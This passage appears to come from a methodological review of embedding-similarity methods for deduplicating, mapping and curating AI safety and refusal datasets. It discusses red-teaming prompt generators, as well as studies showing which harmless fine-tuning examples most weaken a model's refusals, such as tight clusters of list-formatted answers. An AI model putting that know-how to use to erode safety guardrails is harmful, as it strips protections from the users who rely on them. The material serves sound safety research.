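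Stock wording can also raise all the similarity scores in a dataset at once, as anisotropy does. Golchin and Wetter recognised this risk and chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to reduce it. That encoder has very low anisotropy on varied text, but its embeddings of requests that contain the same words still share a component.

Other researchers have chosen not to measure similarity among prompts that share a template. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that process images and text, excludes two groups of prompts from its redundancy count. Within each group, the text follows one template and the image carries the harmful content, so text similarity would be close to 100% whatever the intent.

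The GSM8K comparison uses the same encoder and the same number of texts, so neither can explain the gap. It shows that AdvBench requests are unusually alike, but not whether the similarity comes from wording or intent, because GSM8K's mathematics problems tell different stories and have no comparable stock phrases. A better control would be harmless requests that contain AdvBench's stock phrases but have unrelated subjects, such as a tutorial on repotting an orchid. If these also scored above 0.85 with one another, the phrases alone could explain the result. An auditor could also remove the stock phrases before embedding the requests, or have people judge a sample of pairs. Golchin and Wetter show examples of groups with a shared intent but give no count of judged pairs.

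The objection is weaker at strict cut-offs. Most pairs above 0.99 are probably real copies, and many of those above 0.95 may be too, although two requests can still score above 0.95 when a single changed word reverses the meaning. The 89% figure at 0.85 is the least reliable, since it could include many pairs that share little more than a template.

Golchin and Wetter also argue that one request from each group is enough to test a model on that group's intent. This is plausible for requests that share both wording and intent, but it does not extend to requests that share only intent, because models in the same paper that refused most of the original requests answered most reworded versions.

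### A map of five safety benchmarks

Bennion and colleagues, who sorted the prompts of five public safety datasets into six clusters, wanted to know which harms each dataset covers. They embedded the prompts with a MiniLM encoder and then applied UMAP, an algorithm that flattens embeddings into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. They ran k-means on the result and measured how well the clusters separated with the silhouette score. For each prompt, this is

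s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means that a prompt is far from every other cluster, and 0 means that it lies on a boundary. The average was 0.470, which is the score of a prompt about 1.9 times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own.

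Bennion and colleagues interpret the score of 0.470 as clear separation, but they compared several combinations of encoder, flattening method and distance formula and chose one of the highest-scoring. They also seem to have calculated the score on the flattened points, after UMAP had pulled neighbours together. Without a score for text that has no real clusters, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.470 comes from the prompts.

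The number of harm categories was also partly a choice. One method for choosing the number of clusters gave five and another gave six. Bennion and colleagues used six, partly because an existing list of harms had led them to expect more. They then used GPT-4 to name each cluster based on only four of its prompts.

The two datasets that stood out on the map, GretelAI for privacy and WildGuardMix for self-harm, also have much longer prompts than the rest. The map is a reasonable starting point for reading samples of each dataset, but it is weak evidence that the other datasets neglect those harms.

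### Reading coverage off a plot

Some developers judge coverage by looking at a plot of embeddings. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,000 prompts about the misuse of scientific knowledge in six fields, from chemistry to psychology. Its developers used all-mpnet-base-v2 to embed 300 of these prompts and 300 each from the AdvBench and StrongREJECT test sets, then projected the embeddings into two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm similar to UMAP. The SoSBENCH prompts covered more of the plot, so the developers concluded that they were more diverse.

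The area that a dataset covers on a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a poor measure of its range. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), people commonly read the gaps between clusters as real distances, although neither method preserves them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one can't always tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered or how far away the outliers are. In one of its examples, points at nearly equal distances from one another appear as two distinct clusters. In another, a third of the data are outliers, but the plot doesn't show this.

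Even an accurate plot would not show why the points spread out. Jiang and colleagues deliberately varied the technical names for each hazard, so one hazard could appear in several places because its wording differed. They also took 50 prompts from each field, while the AdvBench sample was random and so probably contained many near-copies. A plot, like k-means clusters, also can't reveal a harm that none of the datasets mentions.

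The same paper contains better evidence about coverage. Jiang and colleagues collected the risks named in the usage policies of seven AI developers and had GPT-4.1 sort the paper's prompts by risk. Their chart, unlike the t-SNE plot, shows that the risks are uneven across fields. They explain that chemistry prompts, for example, rarely involve fraud or privacy.

### Variety, balance and disparity

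A numerical score avoids the distortions of a plot, but a developer has to decide what it should measure. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate diversity into three components in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the texts are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are. A safety dataset could have high variety but poor balance if it includes every kind of harm but half its requests are about fraud.

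Su and colleagues collected 21 measures that turn a set of embeddings into one number and sorted them into four families. Distance-based measures combine the distances between texts, geometry-based ones measure the space the texts occupy, distribution-based ones measure how evenly they fill it, and graph-based ones treat the texts as a network. The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance:

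D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of texts, dᵢⱼ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of texts i and j, and the sum runs over every pair once.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct texts a dataset is worth. To calculate it, a developer puts all the similarities in an n × n table, divides by n and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which measure how much of the dataset lies along each of several independent directions:

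Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they are all perpendicular.

Graph entropy measures how evenly each text's distances to the others are distributed. It first divides each distance by the total for that text, pᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ, and then adds up

G = −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

### A worked example with a missing category

Suppose a dataset has 12 requests, four each about fraud, phishing and malware. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume requests in the same category have identical embeddings. The fraud and malware embeddings are perpendicular, and the phishing embedding lies halfway between them, at 45° to each. The cosine distance between fraud and malware is then 1, and the distance from phishing to either is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

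The requests form 66 pairs. The 16 pairs of one fraud request and one malware request add 16 to the total distance, the 32 pairs with exactly one phishing request add about 9.4, and pairs within a category add nothing. The mean distance is 25.4/66, or 0.38.

If the developer now replaces the phishing requests with two more about fraud and two more about malware, the dataset loses a whole category. Yet the mean rises to 36/66, or 0.55, because the 36 pairs of fraud and malware requests are all at distance 1.

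| Measure | All three categories | No phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Categories present | 3 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Graph entropy | 23.7 | 21.5 |

The Vendi score also rises, because phishing lies between two directions that the dataset already contains. Graph entropy correctly falls, but it would fail in other cases because dividing by the total removes the scale. For example, it would stay the same if every distance in the dataset were halved.

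Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, found the same weakness in mean distance using points in a square. Placing 16 points in four piles, one at each corner, gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more varied arrangement gives 0.71. They proposed that a good measure should rise when any distance grows, rise when a distinct item replaces a duplicate, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined met all three conditions. They constructed two that did, but both take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes another measure and includes a case in which the mean distance and the Vendi score both fall when a distinct point replaces a duplicate.

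### How the measures performed on text

Su and colleagues tested the 21 measures on simulated points and on sentences from Wikipedia, where topics served as categories. For each component, they built a series of five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure ranked them in the right order. In one series, for example, the number of topics rose from 10 to 50 while the balance between topics stayed the same.

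On Wikipedia text embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between its values and the true order. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. The average for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on simulated points, and several other measures did better on all three components. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. The worst measure overall was the area the texts cover after UMAP reduces them to two dimensions, which is close to what a reader estimates from a plot.

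A high score is still hard to interpret because no measure tracked variety, balance or disparity alone. The results also depend on the encoder. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.50 with an encoder from the Qwen3 family. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly with the first encoder but reasonably well with the second.

Su and colleagues recommend different measures for different components. Variety is the most useful component for finding missing harms, and for it they suggest either the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. Adding near-copies lowers the average distance, so a safety dataset with many deliberate rewordings would look less varied. The total length grows with the number of texts, so it can't be used to compare datasets of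 different sizes. The tests also used broad encyclopedia topics, which are probably easier to tell apart than kinds of harmful request.

### Spread in embeddings and spread in risks

Developers also use diversity measures in red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts can be far apart in embedding space yet involve the same risk and style of attack. They instead measured diversity with a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, counting how many of the 154 cells contained at least one prompt. They reported results for three target models.

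| Source of the prompts | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|
| Existing benchmark data | 11–13% |
| Generator rewarded for unsafe answers only | 58–68% |
| Generator that also considers embedding diversity | 74–80% |
| Generator trained on the grid's labels | 96–98% |

The label-based method has an advantage here because the test uses the same grid that guided its training. The table also shows that embedding diversity has some value, since the generator that used it filled 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than the one that ignored diversity. But about a fifth to a quarter of the cells remained empty, and a high average distance would not have shown which ones. The low figure for existing data calls for some caution because the classifier that assigned the risk category read the target model's answer as well as the prompt.

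Mean distance is more defensible when used to follow one source of data over time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured whether a model's test prompts became more alike as it trained. For each harmful goal, Tava averaged the cosine distances between the prompts written for it, then summed these averages over all goals and divided the sum by its value before training. The ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, a loss of nearly two fifths of the original spread.

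A component that all embeddings share shrinks the earlier and later distances by the same factor, so taking their ratio removes that part of the encoder's distortion.

Changes in the prompts themselves do not cancel out. The prompts grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer prompts were already closer together than shorter ones before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the ratio was between 0.68 and 0.72, so length explained some of the apparent loss. Bennion and colleagues could apply the same check to their map.

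Mean distance also hid a difference in style between two runs. At the end of training, the ratio was 0.64 in one and 0.62 in the other, but a single style accounted for 79% of the successful prompts in the first, while four styles each accounted for 17% to 32% in the second. This evidence is only suggestive, because the style labels came from the same encoder as the distances and nobody checked them by hand. Counting near-copies would not settle this either, since Tava notes that prompts built on the same template can fall below the cut-off of 0.95.

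### Labelled categories

Researchers can use labels to find categories with no requests. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, starts from 44 categories of harm. GPT-4 assigned the requests of ten earlier safety datasets to these categories, and the counts were very uneven. Fraud and breaking into computer systems were among the most common categories, while self-harm and violations of personal data were rare. After filtering and deduplication, many categories had too few requests, so the researchers wrote new requests until each category had ten.

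Labels can also replace embeddings in a diversity score. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when their labels match and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues in the Vendi score are each category's share of the texts, and the score is the effective number of categories. In the worked example, the label-based score falls from 3 to 2 when phishing disappears, while the embedding-based score rises.

Someone has to draw up the list of labels, and a harm missing from it can go unnoticed. The model that assigns the labels may also put requests in categories that don't fit. Bennion and colleagues told GPT-4 to label a cluster "Other" if it did not fit their list, and GPT-4 never used that label. People would need to check a sample of the labels, including some from categories that look well covered.

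Labels also don't show repetition within a category, so ten near-copies would satisfy a target of ten requests. Embeddings are more useful for finding this repetition, because a developer who compares only requests with the same label can see which are close together and read them before deleting any. A cluster of requests that fits its label badly may also be a sign that the list is missing a category.

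## Training experiments with similarity-based hardness scores and weights

Researchers use training experiments to test which examples a model would learn most from, because counting near-copies and empty categories in a dataset does not establish this. They choose subsets of the data by some score, train a model on each subset and compare the results. Several of these scores measure how far an example's embedding is from the centre of its own cluster or of another dataset.

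### Distance from a cluster centre

One of these is the hardness score from *Beyond neural scaling laws*, which is 1 minus an example's cosine similarity with its cluster centre. It ignores the direction in which the example lies. Suppose a cluster of requests for phishing emails has its centre at (1, 0, 0), and three of its members have these invented embeddings:

| Example | Embedding | Cosine with centre | Hardness |
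|---|---|---|---|
| A standard request for a fake bank email | (12, 5, 0)/13 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A similar request, garbled by a file error | (3, 4, 0)/5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The only request that imitates a school writing to parents | (3, 0, 4)/5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The garbled request and the school request get the same hardness score, even though the encoder places them far apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.36. A developer therefore keeps both when selecting the hardest examples and drops both when selecting typical ones.

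The same distance can be used to choose which of several duplicates to keep. NVIDIA's deduplication software has three rules: "hard" keeps the item farthest from the centre, "easy" keeps the nearest, and "random" ignores distance. The "hard" rule will tend to keep a damaged copy over an intact one, and "easy" will tend to delete a supposed duplicate that contains an unusual detail that changes the right answer.

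The rule for which duplicate to keep matters more when the similarity cut-off is low. The angles that two vectors make with the centre can differ by at most the angle between the vectors, which is 18° at a cosine of 0.95 and 46° at 0.70. An example 20° from the centre has a hardness of 0.06. Its duplicate could have a hardness of up to 0.21 with a cut-off of 0.95 and up to 0.59 with a cut-off of 0.70.

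Density-based pruning works on whole clusters. In one version, the developer multiplies the average distance of a cluster's members from their centre by the average distance from that centre to neighbouring centres. A cluster with the product Cⱼ then gets this share of the places in the final dataset:

shareⱼ = exp(Cⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Cₖ/τ)

The constant τ controls how unequal the shares are. With τ at 0.1, a tight cluster with a product of 0.02 would get 21% of the places and a loose one with 0.15 would get 79%, whatever their original sizes. That is sensible if the tight cluster consists of repeats. But in safety data, a cluster may be tight because its requests share a template, even though each names a different substance.

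No published study seems to have compared the three keep rules, or tested density-based pruning, on refusal data. The available training experiments use related scores for other purposes.

### Safety examples that resemble later training data

Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals survive better when the original safety examples differ from the later fine-tuning data.

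They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a set of safety examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts, each with an answer from the chat version of Llama 2. To score an example, they used a model without safety training to get the hidden state at the last word of the answer, and averaged its cosine similarity with every example in the later dataset. They trained separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 highest-scoring examples, the same number of lowest-scoring ones, or a random selection.

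Hsiung and colleagues then fine-tuned each model further on one of four datasets: 100 harmless requests with list-like answers, 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the general instruction dataset Alpaca, or SAMSum, a collection of chats with summaries. They then counted how many harmful test requests got unsafe answers.

Their score is also a distance from a centre. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between x and the m embeddings z₁ to zₘ is

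(1/m) · Σ x · zᵢ = x · z̄

where z̄ is the average of the z's. The ranking therefore depends only on the angle between x and z̄. Raw hidden states often have a large component in common, so the averages of quite different datasets can point in similar directions. An example that counts as similar to Alpaca may partly be one that is similar to everything.

Low-similarity safety examples left the model safer than high-similarity ones in 35 of 36 comparisons across five models without additional defences. The exception was Llama 2 7B with 5,000 safety examples, after fine-tuning on the harmful pairs. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. Random selection fell between the two, on average 4.0 points worse than low similarity and 1.8 points better than high similarity. The paper gives 10.33 points as the largest reduction, but its results include reductions of up to 20 points, for Gemma 2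 2B after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

However, much of the gap existed before the later fine-tuning. The table shows the high-similarity models' rate of unsafe answers minus the low-similarity models' rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four later datasets.

| Model | Safety examples | Gap before later fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
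| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

Hsiung and colleagues say the three kinds of subset produce equally safe models at first. That is true of Llama 2 7B, but across all nine rows the gap averaged 3.9 points before the later fine-tuning and 5.8 after. Low-similarity examples may therefore make models safer in general, as well as making that safety last longer. Some gaps may also have shrunk because nearly all the models ended up giving many unsafe answers.

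For Llama 2 7B, which had equal starting points, the later gap is two to three points. The percentages come in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300 test requests. With that many requests, the standard error of a difference between two models is up to about 4 points, so a single gap of this size is weak evidence. The consistent direction across comparisons is stronger evidence, although the comparisons are not fully independent. The high- and low-similarity subsets of 5,000 must share at least 2,226 examples, because the pool has only 7,774, and this overlap probably narrows the gap.

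The number of examples mattered more than their similarity for that model. When Hsiung and colleagues used all 7,774 examples, an average of 49% of its answers were unsafe after the later fine-tuning, compared with 54% for the low-similarity 5,000 and 56% for the high-similarity 5,000.

### Tight clusters of harmless data

The later data can also be scored. Hsiung and colleagues compared two ways of finding harmless examples that weaken refusals. The first, from earlier work, ranks examples by their average similarity to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and had picked mainly list-formatted text from Alpaca. For the second, they grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters with k-means, chose a cluster of list-formatted examples and drew 100 of them at random.

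They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which gave no unsafe answers at the start, on each set of 100:

| Source of the 100 examples | Ranked by similarity to harmful examples | Drawn from one tight cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 41% unsafe | 56% unsafe |
| Dolly, another instruction set | 52% unsafe | 69% unsafe |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful pairs raised the figure to 75%. Closeness to harmful text was therefore not the best predictor of which harmless text does damage. The Alpaca cluster contained items such as three tips for staying healthy.

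Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to how similar the examples are to one another, arguing that a model overfits when trained on a narrow set. They argue that the list format is not essential, but they deliberately chose a cluster of lists, and the examples they print from the Dolly cluster are also short lists and classifications. Separating the effect of similarity from that of format would require training on a tight cluster of ordinary prose and on a varied set of lists.

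If they are right about narrowness, deduplicating a customer's data or pruning it by density might protect refusals by thinning such clusters, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Using the trained model's own hidden states

Another way to find harmless examples that weaken refusals is to measure similarity inside the model that will be trained. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) first looked for the layer that most influences refusals. They scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted refusals on 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill time. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

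They then took 100 harmful requests and averaged that layer's hidden states twice, once with refusals as the answers (s) and once with harmful answers (u). An example with hidden state r gets the score

score(r) = cos(r, u) − cos(r, s)

A high score means the example looks more like a harmful answer than a refusal. Subtracting one cosine from the other largely cancels what the two averages share, including subject matter and any dominant direction equally present in both. When Li and colleagues used only the similarity to harmful answers, the ranking separated damaging examples from harmless ones less well.

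These hidden states can differ from the output of a separate sentence encoder. Developers often give an encoder only the request. The hidden states here come from a request with its answer, and from a layer chosen for its effect on refusals, so they can reflect whether the model is refusing or complying. An encoder would also give the same ranking for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, while the ranking from hidden states depends on the model. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 516 had point-by-point answers with Llama 3's hidden states and 872 with Llama 3.1's.

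The ranking predicted damage well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 Alpaca examples chosen in different ways and measured unsafe answers on HarmBench:

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| 1,000 at random | 18.5% |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 39.0% |
| 1,000 with the lowest scores | 0.0% |

The method did better in most settings than three other selection methods, two that compare gradients and one that trains a ranking model. The exceptions include Llama 3 with Dolly, where a gradient-based method found more damaging examples on two of the three safety tests.

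Removing the suspicious examples had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical and mathematical data and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. Across three models, an average of 20.1% of answers were then unsafe, compared with 22.8% with random selection. The reduction ranged from zero for Llama 3.1 with mathematics to 6 percentage points for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with programming.

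Length and format could explain much of the ranking's success. In the ranking based on Llama 3's hidden states, answers averaged 354 tokens in the top 1,000 Alpaca examples and 47 in the bottom 1,000, so training on the top group used about seven and a half times as much answer text. The top group had 516 point-by-point answers and the bottom group had 4. Since refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, the difference between the two reference averages may partly measure length. Li and colleagues suggest that long, point-by-point answers disrupt the model's tendency to refuse briefly, but they did not test a selection based on length alone.

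### Selecting synthetic examples close to real ones

Similarity has worked more clearly in training safety classifiers. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) generated 1 million synthetic user requests, half safe and half unsafe, to train a classifier with 300 million parameters. They embedded the synthetic requests with an existing safety classifier, compared them with a small set of real requests that had the same label, and kept the synthetic requests with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60.

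The filter raised the F1 score on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, from 0.55 to 0.77. It is somewhat unclear what the filter measured, because the text describes comparing each synthetic request with the average of the real ones, while the formula uses the single closest real request. An unusual synthetic request that resembles one real request would pass the filter in the formula but might fail the one described in the text.

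The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of similarity filtering from that of dataset size. The score of 0.55 came from all 1 million synthetic requests, but an unfiltered set of 100,000 scored 0.59. The paper doesn't give the size of the filtered set. However, the filtered set still scored 0.18 higher than the unfiltered set of 100,000, so a smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the result.

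It is less clear what kind of request the filter removed. Ilin and colleagues describe the low-similarity requests as outliers, and many may have been nonsense or mislabelled. Because the embeddings came from a safety classifier, a harmless request labelled "unsafe" would probably lie far from the truly unsafe ones. The filter may therefore have helped largely by removing labelling errors rather than by finding realistic text.

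The same filter could also delete correctly labelled unsafe requests that the existing classifier fails to recognise, which might be among the most valuable in the set. It could also delete requests that contain new slang or a type of harm missing from the real sample. A test on ToxicChat would largely miss this loss, since both the synthetic data and the real examples used in the filter came from ToxicChat. The paper reports no result for this filter on other test sets. Reading a sample of the rejected requests could reveal the loss, as could testing the classifier on harms that the real examples don't cover.

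Ilin and colleagues wanted a classifier that works on a known kind of message, and their results favour training examples close to a reference set. Hsiung and colleagues' results favour examples far from the reference set, but their goal was to train refusals that persist after training on other data. A developer therefore has to choose the reference set and the goal before using a similarity score to measure an example's value.

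### Scores based on what the model does

Instead of measuring where a text lies, a developer can measure how the model responds to it. The method in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which cut a safety dataset by 98.3%, does this for reasoning models. A small classifier reads the model's hidden state at each point in its chain of thought and estimates the probability that it will refuse. In poorly protected models, this probability is often high during the reasoning and then falls sharply just before the answer. Each training example gets the score

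drop = highest refusal probability during reasoning − refusal probability at the end

The method selects the examples with the largest drops, where the model seems to detect the harm but answers anyway. The table shows the share of attacks that got unsafe answers from models with 8 and 7 billion parameters on two public tests.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
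|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Judging model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples protected the models slightly less well than the full set. The experiment didn't include a random set of 700, which might have done nearly as well, since developers have obtained large safety gains from small datasets before, such as the 1,000 examples of *STAR-1*. It also didn't include 700 examples chosen with embeddings, so it can't show that the drop is a better guide than similarity.

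*Pharmacist* trains a selector model to rank safety examples by how much they help protect against later harmful fine-tuning. The selector's usefulness doesn't show whether a fixed similarity score would have chosen the same examples.

Rewards offer a third measure of difficulty. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from scores. A grading model scored several answers to each harmful prompt on safety and usefulness, and the prompt's difficulty was 1 minus the average score. After dropping the easiest tenth of the prompts, Sun and colleagues sampled the rest with weights proportional to

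exp(−(d − d*)² / (2s²))

where d is the difficulty, d* is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts and s is their standard deviation. If d* is 0.5 and s is 0.2, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.7 gets 61% of the maximum weight and one with 0.9 gets 14%. The hardest prompts stay in the pool but rarely enter the training set.

Two reward curves show that training stabilized on this selection but not on randomly sampled prompts. Sun and colleagues report no final safety scores for the model trained on random prompts, and their safety results reflect the whole method, including its detailed rewards. They also did not test selection by embeddings.

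Scores based on a model's behaviour can adapt as the model learns, but they don't fully separate garbled requests from rare ones, because a model may do badly on both. Ilin and colleagues scored examples by a small classifier's loss, dropped the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and kept those of the rest that were harder than average. The 20% cutoff was a rule of thumb, and some of the deleted examples may have been correct but rare. A geometric rule that keeps the hardest examples would instead retain both the garbled requests and the rare ones.

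### Separating similarity from size, length and format

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a similarity score. They differ most in whether they compare the selected examples with a random set of the same size:

| Source | Score | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues | average cosine with later training data | yes |
| Li and colleagues | similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to refusals | yes |
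| Ilin and colleagues | cosine with real examples | no |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | drop in refusal probability | no |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 minus average reward | random prompts, but only reward curves |

Hsiung and colleagues come closest, because they fixed the number of examples and compared high, low and random similarity across five models. But they did not match the subsets for length, format or type of harm. A safety example could be far from Alpaca because its refusal is unusually long or the harm it concerns is unusual, and either could change what the model learns. Li and colleagues also fixed the number of examples, but their measurements show large differences in length and format.

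None of the five studies compared its selection with one made by a general-purpose sentence encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The similarity scores that worked came from language models' hidden states or from a safety classifier, and most were computed on text that included the answer. These results are therefore poor evidence for or against the encoders that developers use to deduplicate requests.

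A cleaner test would first group the examples by answer length, format and type of harm, then pick equal numbers of high-, low- and random-similarity examples from each group. It would make this selection once with the trained model's hidden states and once with a sentence encoder, and repeat each training run several times, since the gaps in Hsiung's results are often only a few points. A simpler first check would be to fine-tune a model on the long, point-by-point answers with low scores in Li and colleagues' data. If those weakened refusals as much as the high-scoring ones did, length and format would be enough to explain the damage.
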